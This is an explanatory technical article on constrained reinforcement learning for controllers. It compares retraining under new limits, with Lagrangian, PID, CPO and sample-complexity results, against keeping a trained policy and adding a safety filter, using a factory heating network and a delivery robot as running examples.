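# Retraining or reusing a reinforcement-learning controller when its constraints change

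## Controllers, constraints and what can change after deployment

A controller, such as a thermostat, is a device or program that reads measurements from a system and repeatedly decides what the system should do next. In reinforcement learning (RL), engineers define a numerical score instead of writing the decision rule by hand. They let a learning algorithm try out actions on the system or a simulation of it, and keep the rule that scores best. That rule suits the requirements that held during training, but those requirements can change later, for example when a city caps the speed of delivery robots or a factory buys another boiler. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its limits, can then train a new controller under the new requirements or keep the old one and correct its actions.

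### The parts of a learned controller

An RL controller has run the heating network of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, a testbed for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes each part of that controller. The factory gets its heat from a boiler, a storage tank and two gas-fired units that also generate electricity.

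The **state** is the condition of the system at one moment. The controller reads three temperatures per storage tank, the heat demand, which machines are on and for how long, the factory's electricity demand and the current energy prices. These readings capture only part of the true state, because three temperatures are not enough to determine how much heat a layered tank holds. The **action** is what the controller chooses. Here, it chooses one of three settings for each of four devices every 180 seconds, so there are at most 81 combinations. The **reward** is a number the controller receives after each action. In Darmstadt, spending on electricity, gas and maintenance lowers the reward, as do penalties for lukewarm water, switching machines on and cutting their runs short.

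The **return** is the total reward over an episode, here a week, or 3,360 decisions. Training usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>*t*</sup> for some γ below 1. The **policy**, π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until the return stops improving.

The Darmstadt controller also has constraints, which are enforced in different ways. Some are penalties in the reward. The three-hour minimum run time for the gas-fired units is also enforced by a mask, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The buffer tank's temperature range, 45 to 85 °C during production, is enforced outside the policy. If the tank leaves that range, the older rule-based controller takes over until the temperature returns to it. An engineer could therefore change the 85 °C limit without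 changing the network. Changing the penalty for switching machines on would require further training, because the network was trained with the old penalty.

### The constrained problem

Putting unwanted events into the reward as penalties forces the designer to guess the weights, and a wrong guess gives a policy that breaks the limit. The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward *r*, a discount factor γ and the dynamics *P*, which give the probability of each next state after each action. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost *c*, which counts the unwanted events, and a cost limit *d*. The task is then

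$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

𝔼 is the expected value, an average over the randomness in the system and any randomness in the policy. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the policies that meet all the limits the feasible set, and the theory must assume that this set is not empty. Many training methods turn the limit back into a penalty per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training.

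### A robot with three routes

Take a delivery robot that makes the same trip every day and can go three ways.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The reward represents fast delivery, and the cost is the number of close passes between the robot and pedestrians, which is the same on every trip along a given route. The robot's makers trained it on reward alone, so it takes route A.

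Real delivery robots choose far more often than once a trip. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that drove through Zurich and Seville. One policy sets the robot's target velocity ten times a second, using two waypoints, the terrain around it and its last 20 recorded positions. A second policy turns that velocity into joint and wheel movements. The incentive is still much the same as in the table, because training in simulation rewarded the shortest path.

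Suppose the operator sets *d* = 2. Route A exceeds the limit, while Route B meets it and earns 7. A better solution to the CMDP is for the robot to take A on a random third of days and B on the rest. Its expected cost is then ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 8. Altman showed that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though the policy may have to randomise like this.

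### Average limits and hard constraints

An operator might reasonably object to that solution, because on one day in three the robot makes four close passes, twice the limit, and the policy still satisfies the formula. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the general point that the CMDP limit applies to all starting states and runs pooled together, so even an optimal policy can meet it while individual runs violate the condition the operator cared about.

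A hard constraint has to hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big]=1 \quad \text{for every } t ,$$

where ξ is the most cost that any single step may incur. They also list versions in between, such as a cap on the probability that an episode ever touches an unsafe state, or a cap on the episode's total cost that must hold with certainty. The choice changes the robot's best policy. With an average of at most 2 it earns 8. With at most 2 on every single trip it must take B and earns 7, and if no close pass may ever happen it is left with C and 4.

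Whether a constraint should apply on average or at every moment depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on robot arms and pressure limits in chemical plants as cases where exceeding the limit once can wreck the equipment, so limiting the average is no use. An average limit suits total energy use. Speed limits should be hard constraints. San José's draft rules would limit delivery robots to 5 mph on sidewalks, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. Lee and colleagues' robot averaged 1.68 metres per second in Zurich, or about 3.8 mph, but that average doesn't show whether it ever exceeded 5 mph.

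The two kinds of limit become equivalent as the average limit approaches zero. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the probability of any violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of violations. So an average limit of 0.01 means that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation, and a limit of zero rules out violations for the starting conditions that the average covers. The first guarantee fails if costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a policy can delay its violations until late in the episode, when they barely affect the total.

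Hard constraints are difficult to learn, and many systems enforce them with a separate safety filter, a run-time check that replaces dangerous actions. The Darmstadt fallback is similar but weaker. It acts only after the tank has left its range, so it can shorten a violation but not prevent one.

Both kinds of limit also depend on the cost measuring the right thing. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes this point about expected-cost limits. Restaurant Business reported that when the council of Glendale, California, discussed delivery robots, one member recalled a robot with a missing wheel blocking a ramp for disabled people. A cost that counts close passes would not have registered the blocked ramp.

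### What can change

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines the general case as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in which the dynamics, reward, cost and limit can each differ from one period to the next. An operator's changes can be classified by which of these four they alter.

| Change | Symbol | What training still gets right | What it gets wrong |
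|---|---|---|---|
| New limit on the same cost | *d* | Dynamics, reward, cost | The balance between reward and cost |
| New cost function | *c* | Dynamics, reward | Cost predictions |
| Newly forbidden region or action | *c* with a limit of zero, or the list of actions | Dynamics, reward | Any plan that uses what is now forbidden |
| New objective | *r* | Dynamics, cost | Reward predictions |
| New dynamics | *P* | The reward and cost of a single known step | Every longer prediction |

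A new limit is the mildest change. If the operator loosens the limit, the old policy still satisfies it but earns less reward than it could. If the operator tightens the limit, the old policy may violate it, but everything the controller learned about its environment still holds. The same external rule can be a mild change for one robot and a larger one for another. San José's 5 mph limit is a new *d* for a robot that trained with a speed limit, but a new *c* for one that trained only to be quick.

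With a new cost function, the usual methods have to retrain from scratch even if the reward stays as it was, as Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, point out. The reason is that the network's long-run cost predictions mix up where the policy goes and what each place costs. Their remedy is to learn the two separately. Let *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. The long-run cost of that action is then

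$$K(s,a)=\sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,c(s') ,$$

and when an obstacle moves, only *c* needs relearning. There is a catch, which is that *M* records the travels of a particular policy. It gives the new cost of carrying on as before, and it goes out of date as the policy starts to behave differently. Girstl and colleagues tested the idea in a two-dimensional maze with four possible moves. They liken it to common benchmark tasks but concede that it does not fully represent the challenges modern RL takes on.

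Forbidden regions are often imposed after a controller has been trained. Glendale, for example, paused food delivery robots that had, in one councilmember's words, "just appeared on our streets". Closing a street to robots does not change how a robot moves, and *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that goals and hazard maps can change while the dynamics stay the same. In Lee and colleagues' system, a human expert prepares a map of permitted paths that steers the robot away from private property, so closing a street could be done by editing the map. Removing an action from the controller's options is just as easy mechanically, but a policy that has always taken action A may have no sensible preference between B and C when A is no longer allowed.

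The Darmstadt controller takes the current electricity price as an input, so a high price one afternoon is ordinary variation. A new pricing model, however, changes the objective. Lademann and colleagues expect that such changes may mean adapting the simulator and retraining the controller, generally with a new search for good training settings.

Changes in dynamics do the most damage, because the same action now has a different effect and the controller can break a limit that nobody altered. For example, Coursey and colleagues remove a leg from a simulated running robot but keep its speed limit at 3.2096 metres per second. One alternative to retraining is to add a small adaptive controller underneath a fixed policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with a similar simulated robot. The fixed policies struggled when the robot's joint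 friction changed 200,000 steps into deployment, and the added controller was meant to make the joints respond as they had before.

The operator may not have kept everything that training learned. The delivery robot's policy amounts to "take A". B's value of 7 is recorded, if anywhere, in the value estimates that many algorithms learn alongside the policy, and these are not always deployed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising system uses neural networks only during training, and that the company deploys just the bidding controller they tuned. A robot trained on reward alone never learned the costs of 4, 1 and 0, so someone has to measure them before they can be used.

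### Learning by acting, learning from logs

**Online** learning gathers new experience by acting. This is risky on the real system, since a policy that will be safe once trained can do harm while it is learning. Mistakes in a simulator do no harm, but the simulator has to be accurate. After calibration, the Darmstadt model was still off by 6% on electrical energy and 5% on gas over two days, and the controller did markedly worse on the real plant than in simulation.

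**Offline** learning uses logs of past operation and so adds no new risk. Production systems prepare for it by recording the probability of each action they take, which lets engineers reweight old outcomes to estimate how a different policy would have done. Reweighting can't help with actions that never occurred, so if the robot has only ever taken A, engineers can't use its logs to evaluate B. According to the economics survey, many papers labelled "real-world" contain only results from simulators or backtests, which replay historical data.

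The options differ in how much they change the policy's weights. Retraining starts again from random weights under the new constraint. Fine-tuning continues from the existing weights, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) clips each update so that the weights stay in a region where the policy provably remains safe on its original task. An operator who expected the change could have trained a conditioned policy, which takes the cost limit as an input. Another option would have been to train an agent like the one in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adapts to a new task from its own recent history, within a cost budget the user sets and without changing its weights. The remaining options, together called post-processing, work on a frozen policy, whose weights no longer change. A safety filter can override the policy's actions, a second signal can reweight them, or the operator can keep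 several frozen policies and choose among them at each step, as Chehade and colleagues do. For the delivery robot, post-processing could be just a check that rejects A, provided something else then chooses between B and C.

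## Retraining online under a constraint

Retraining needs a learning algorithm that can maximise reward while keeping cost within a limit. The most common ones use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost that rises and falls during training until the limit holds.

### Putting a price on cost

At a given multiplier λ the controller collects *r* − λ*c* at each step instead of *r*, and any standard algorithm can maximise the total. Let *J*<sub>r</sub>(π) be a policy's expected return and *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) its expected total cost. The constrained problem becomes

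$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The inner maximum finds the best policy for a given penalty weight λ, and the outer minimum finds λ. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes the policy's value arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and the minimum is at λ = 0, so the limit adds no penalty.

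With the penalty subtracted, the delivery robot's route A has value 10 − 4λ, B has value 7 − λ, and C has value 4 for every λ. The last two columns below add λ*d* to the largest of these values, which gives the quantity inside the outer minimum.

| λ | A | B | C | Best route | Total, limit 2 | Total, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | A or B | **8** | 6.5 |
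| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | B | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | B or C | 10 | **5.5** |
| 4 | −6 | 3 | 4 | C | 12 | 6 |

With a limit of 2, the right price is 1. A and B are then equally good, so the price alone does not determine how often the robot should take each. Meeting the limit exactly requires the earlier mix of one-third A and two-thirds B, which earns 8. With a limit of 0.5, the right price is 3. B and C then tie, and an even split between them earns 5.5.

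An operator can also use the multiplier to see how much a looser limit would earn. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 would earn the robot another 0.1 per trip, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn another 0.3. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mapped this trade-off on eight simulated tasks by training 25 policies per task, each at a different fixed λ between 0.1 and 10, and found that it varied a great deal. They also trained with a learned λ at two limits per task, and the size of the change in the limit was a poor guide to its effect on return. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut a robot's return from about 23 to under 7 when it had to reach goals among hazards, but left it at about 42 when it had to run in a circle without crossing a boundary.

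### The training loop

The right penalty weight for the constraint is not known in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. In each round, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, records the rewards and costs, updates the policy using the current weight, and then updates the weight.

Many implementations build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. PPO estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more return it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The constrained version, PPO-Lagrangian, estimates a second advantage for cost and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, combines the two:

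$$A(s,a)=A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a).$$

Actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, also divide the whole expression by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause an oversized step. They keep separate estimators for reward and cost because a single estimator of *r* − λ*c* would go out of date whenever λ changed.

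The price update is a single line:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\text{measured cost}-d)\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. The learning rate α sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose the delivery robot retrains with *d* = 2, α = 0.25 and λ starting at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it picks the best route outright in each round and chooses A if there is a tie.

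| Round | λ at the start | Route | Cost | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | B | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | A | 4 | 1.5 |

From round 3 onwards the robot repeats A, B, B. Over each cycle its average cost is 2 and its average reward is 8, which is the optimum. But one round in three still has four close passes, and training never settles on a single policy that solves the problem. An engineer who stops after round 6 and keeps the latest policy will deploy route A, whose cost is twice the limit. To get the optimal average, the engineer has to keep the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random for each trip.

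The two extra rounds on A at the start also leave a permanent excess of close passes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is α times the running sum of past violations, which holds exactly as long as λ never hits zero. The total excess so far is therefore λ/α, here between 4 and 6 close passes that later rounds never offset. With α = 0.025, the excess would be at least 40. With the original α and a limit of 0.5, λ has to climb to 3, and the robot makes 12 close passes too many on the way. Nevertheless, the convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, as Stooke and colleagues note.

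Neural-network policies add another difficulty because they move only part of the way towards the best response in each round. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it peaks when cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes cost well below the limit, λ gradually falls, and cost rises above the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or overshoot of this kind in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

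Solving for the best λ exactly in each round makes matters worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the best λ is zero whenever the average cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. A very high learning rate for λ comes close to this. When Stooke and colleagues raised theirs a hundredfold, the cost stopped oscillating, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, describes the same tradeoff, in which a large initial λ or learning rate can lead to low reward and a small one can lead to violations.

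### Steadier multipliers

Stooke and colleagues' remedy came from control engineering. The standard update responds only to the accumulated error, which engineers call integral control. Most industrial controllers add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The resulting PID rule for the multiplier is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big),$$

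where Δ is measured cost minus the limit, *I* is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. The three *K*s are gains that the engineer must choose. Setting *K*<sub>P</sub> and *K*<sub>D</sub> to zero gives back the standard method.

PID does little for the three-route robot. With *K*<sub>P</sub> = *K*<sub>I</sub> = 0.25 and no derivative term, the robot first takes B in round 3 instead of round 4 but still ends up repeating A, B, B, because no route has a cost of exactly 2. The extra terms help when a policy can change in small steps. On a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons while avoiding obstacles, the proportional term damped most of the swings in cost without lowering the return much. Adding the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

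Later comparisons are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of training the cost was over the limit under each multiplier rule, on two simulated driving tasks. Their own rule, ADRC, adds a running estimate of disturbances to the cost and gradually lowers the limit from the policy's starting cost to *d*.

| Multiplier rule, with PPO | Pushing a box | Racing to goals |
|---|---|---|
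| Standard | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% |

Even the best of these spent over 40% of training in violation, partly by design, since a limit that starts high permits violations early on. ADRC was also sensitive to some of its settings in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although they present it as a way to avoid PID's sensitivity to its gains. On the racing task, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 63% depending on how fast the limit tightened, and from 20% to 70% depending on one gain. Most of these rates were still well below PID's 79% in the same test.

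Spoor and colleagues found that neither the standard rule nor PID was consistently better. On the circle task, the standard rule earned slightly more reward at a cost limit of 10, and PID earned more at 25. On the goal task with a limit of 10, PID's average cost ended at 27, nearly three times the limit, while the standard rule's ended at 9. Tuning may be part of the explanation. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. Still, an operator could easily choose similar gains for an unfamiliar system.

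Yu and colleagues report that on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only first-person video, the standard multiplier finished within its limit in 3 of 18 settings and PID in 9, and PID earned more reward in all 18. Most of the misses were small, such as 52 against a limit of 50. Their own method met the limit in every setting, and in 6 of them it also earned more reward than human players. It starts penalising the policy before the average cost reaches the limit. To do this, it adds a second average that gives the most weight to the highest-scoring episodes, which suggest where training is taking the policy. On two simulated walking robots, the standard method was over the limit for 39% and 42% of training updates, compared with 7% and 13% for theirs. Their multiplier changed about ten times as much per update, so a steady multiplier doesn't show that a training run is safe.

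Handling several constraints at once is harder because each has its own multiplier and all the multipliers affect the same policy. In the multi-constraint experiments of *LOCU* (2026), PID multipliers tracked their limits steadily only within a narrow range of gains. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and Romoff (2022) trained video-game characters under up to five constraints, including staying out of lava and not running out of energy. With standard multipliers, the character became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal.

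They also studied limits that no policy can meet. The multiplier then rises without end and training becomes unstable. For example, if the city closed route C to the delivery robot and the limit stayed at 0.5, the lowest-cost remaining route would have a cost of 1, and λ would rise by 0.125 every round. Roy and Romoff's fix rescales the multipliers so that they sum to one. This keeps training stable, although the limit still cannot be met.

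Hard constraints raise a further problem because an average penalty cannot single out the states where a violation is close. Some methods therefore train a second network that gives each state its own penalty multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks can set the multiplier too high for safe states near a hazard, and can lose the multipliers they learned for dangerous states once the policy stops visiting those states.

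### Limiting each policy update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, does without a slowly learned price. At every update it solves a small constrained problem around the current policy π<sub>k</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

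The states in these averages come from running π<sub>k</sub> and the actions from the candidate policy π. The first condition predicts the candidate's cost from the current policy's data. That prediction is reliable only for similar policies, so the second condition keeps *D*, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved, below a small number δ. The policies that satisfy the second condition form the trust region. If the current policy is already over the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. With accurate estimates, the delivery robot would gradually shift probability away from A and settle on a single policy that takes A a third of the time and B otherwise, without cycling.

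CPO also comes with a guarantee for each update. The new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\kappa ,$$

where κ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of κ is about 1,400. Against a limit of 25, that allows far more excess than most operators would tolerate. What keeps CPO near its limit in practice is mostly the small steps, together with a search that shortens any step whose measured cost comes out too high. Stooke and colleagues call that search time-consuming, and they cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

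Methods derived from CPO are still competitive. Yu and colleagues compared one of them, FOCOPS, with PPO-Lagrangian on five simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. Both methods met the limit on four robots and slightly exceeded it on the fifth. On those four, FOCOPS had the lower cost, and on three of them it also had the higher reward, though most of the differences in reward were smaller than the variation between runs.

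The factor of 1,400 grows without bound as γ approaches 1, which is a problem for plants that run continuously, where next month's performance matters as much as today's. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops ACPO, a trust-region method for limits on the long-run average cost. Its bound depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades instead of on γ.

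Lyapunov methods, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues introduced in 2018 and extended in 2019, split the overall limit *d* into a condition for each state. They construct a function *L*(*s*) that acts as the cost budget remaining in state *s* and is at most *d* in the starting state. The policy may choose only actions for which the immediate cost plus the expected discounted budget in the next state is no more than *L*(*s*). If this condition holds in every state, the total expected cost cannot exceed *d*. Finding a good *L* is difficult. According to Stooke and colleagues, these methods had mixed results compared with Lagrangian ones and took considerable work to implement.

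### What a new run can find

The main argument for retraining is that the best behaviour under the new constraint may be something the old policy never did. The delivery robot has only ever taken A. During retraining, it also tries B and C, learns how much each counts towards the operator's limit, and works out the best mix for that limit.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot trained without a constraint earned a reward of 5,978 per 1,000-step episode. Its constraint cost was 958 because it broke its speed limit at nearly every step. A check that corrected each offending action would have had to intervene just as often, leaving little of the original policy to reuse. With PPO-Lagrangian, the robot learned a new policy that walked slowly. It earned 3,206, a little over half the original reward, and its cost of 22 was within the limit of 25.

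Training with a constraint can occasionally find a policy with higher reward than training without one. On a HASARD task called Armament Burden, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 9.7 at a cost of 109. Yu and colleagues' method earned 19.5 at a cost of 13, slightly more than the human average reward of 18.6. The best possible reward without a constraint is at least as high as the best with one, so unconstrained PPO must have got stuck on a poor policy. Operators have little reason to expect this gain, because the constraint reduced reward on most of the other tasks at the same difficulty level.

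### What a new run costs

The violations described so far all happened in simulation, but on a real system they would be the strongest reason not to retrain. A policy with random weights has not been trained to respect the limit, and the standard multiplier starts to penalize violations only after they have occurred. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller first learned to follow electricity demand, breaking its temperature limits as it did so, and came within them later in training as the multipliers rose.

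The number of steps alone makes online retraining impractical for most real systems. Spoor and colleagues trained each policy for 35 million steps. The Darmstadt heating controller makes one decision every three minutes, so it would need about 200 years to take that many steps. A delivery robot that sets its speed ten times a second would need 40 days of continuous driving. If it exceeded its limit as often as the walking robots Yu and colleagues trained with the standard method, it would be over the limit for about 16 of those days.

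So retraining nearly always means retraining in a simulator. Computing time is then a modest expense. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 processor-core hours for 2,480 runs, or 23 core-hours per run. The simulator is the larger expense, and constrained policies are unusually sensitive to its errors because training pushes them up to the limit. If a simulator understated cost by 6%, which is the size of the Darmstadt model's error on electrical energy, a policy trained to a cost of exactly 25 would incur about 26.6 on the real system. Engineers can train to a lower limit to leave a margin, and the multiplier gives the reward lost per unit of margin. For the delivery robot, a margin of 0.1 reduces reward by 0.1 at a limit of 2 and by 0.3 at a limit of 0.5.

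Each new constraint also needs its own run, and usually several, because the result varies with the random seed. On the circle task with a limit of 25, the standard method's return averaged 42 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 10. PID adds gains that may need retuning for each task, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) also notes. Starting from the old weights can shorten the process but carries other risks.

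### How many episodes a guarantee takes

The benchmark results don't guarantee that a new run will succeed on a different system. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove how many episodes are enough in the worst case, for systems small enough for the algorithm to keep a separate record for every state and action. The learner knows the reward and cost of each action but has to learn the dynamics by running full episodes.

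They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases its return must be within ε of the best possible, and the result must hold with a high probability that the engineer chooses. The numbers of episodes are

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{(strict)} .$$

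*S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode. Reward and cost per step lie between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed *H*. Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The Slater constant, ζ, is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The delivery robot's safest route has an expected cost of 0, so ζ equals the limit, which is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

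The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for problems with no constraint, so if small violations are acceptable, a constraint does not substantially increase the worst-case number of episodes. The strict bound is larger by a factor of *H*²/ζ². With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.5, and ignoring the omitted factors, the relaxed formula gives 1.6 million episodes. The strict one gives 40 million when ζ = 2 and 640 million when ζ = 0.5, a sixteenfold increase due entirely to the tighter limit. These are worst cases, and actual systems may be much easier.

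The reason is that a learner with imperfect estimates can be sure of respecting a limit only if it leaves a safety margin Δ and aims for *d* − Δ, say, instead of *d*. One way to hit that lower target is to take the best policy and swap in the safest one on a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which loses at most *H* in return each time. The average loss is then sure to stay within ε/2 only if Δ is at most ζε/(2*H*). A small ζ therefore requires a small margin, which works only if the cost estimates are accurate to within Δ. Replacing ε with this Δ in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound, apart from a constant factor of 4.

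A better algorithm could not avoid this. The strict bound matches a known lower limit for learners that can sample the outcome of any action in any state on request, which is easier than learning from whole episodes. For constraints on long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a similar proof using problems in which one choice earns nothing and satisfies the constraint by ζ, while another earns ½ and misses it by ζ. Liu and colleagues' strict method also takes ζ as an input, so an operator would have to know roughly how safe the safest policy is before training starts.

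### What "zero violation" covers

The strict guarantee of zero violation applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, so the system may exceed its limit during training. The returned policy is a mixture which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for an episode, as the delivery robot would with A, B and B. The mixture's expected cost is within the limit, but some of the policies in it, and many individual episodes, may exceed it.

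Liu and colleagues use another measure for the learning process. They add up each episode's expected cost minus the limit over the whole of training and count a violation only if the total is positive, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. In the strict setting, the learner aims below the limit, and later episodes gradually offset the excess from early ones. However, they do not undo any harm done early in training, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian.

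Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, use a stricter measure that adds up only the excesses. By this measure, the robot's A, B, B cycle adds two violations every three rounds for as long as it runs. Their algorithm limits the total to roughly the square root of the number of episodes, even when ζ is zero, as it is for a robot that may make no close passes. Quadrupling the length of training only doubles this limit. Violations become rarer, but the bound doesn't rule them out at any stage.

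To rule out violations during learning, a learner needs knowledge that it does not get from its own trials. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration methods usually rest on strong assumptions, such as at least partly known dynamics. A safety filter that runs during training needs similar knowledge. Other methods start from a policy known to be safe, with its true cost on record. An operator who loosens a limit can use the old policy, whose logs show its cost, but one who tightens a limit usually has no such policy.

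## Filtering the actions of a trained controller

An operator who tightens a limit can keep the old policy and add a safety filter, also called a shield, that overrides dangerous actions. The filter can keep the system safe with any policy, as long as the filter's model of the system is right. How well the system performs depends on the policy, and especially on whether engineers trained it with the filter in place.

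### The filter loop

Suppose a city closes the last stretch of the delivery robot's route A to robots. The operator keeps the old policy and adds a filter. At each step:

1. The policy reads the state *s* and proposes an action *a*.
2. The filter works out which states *a* could lead to and tests whether all of them are in the safe set, Ω.
3. If they are, the robot carries out *a*. If not, it carries out a fallback action that keeps it in Ω, such as braking.

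The safe set Ω consists of the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid a violation forever. It is smaller than the set of states without a violation. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the closed stretch at that speed, it hasn't broken the rule yet but can no longer avoid doing so, so its state is outside Ω. Every state in Ω has at least one action that leads only to states in Ω, so the filter only has to check one step ahead, as long as it does so at every step.

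Let *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) be the set of actions that keep the system in Ω. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter φ by two conditions that hold for every state in Ω:

$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The condition on the left makes the filter safe. The condition on the right stops it from intervening when it doesn't need to.

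*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) lists three ways a filter can correct an action. Masking, which the Darmstadt controller uses, rules out unsafe actions in advance. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, and projection picks the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. All three either allow an action or block it, unlike methods that only make some actions less likely.

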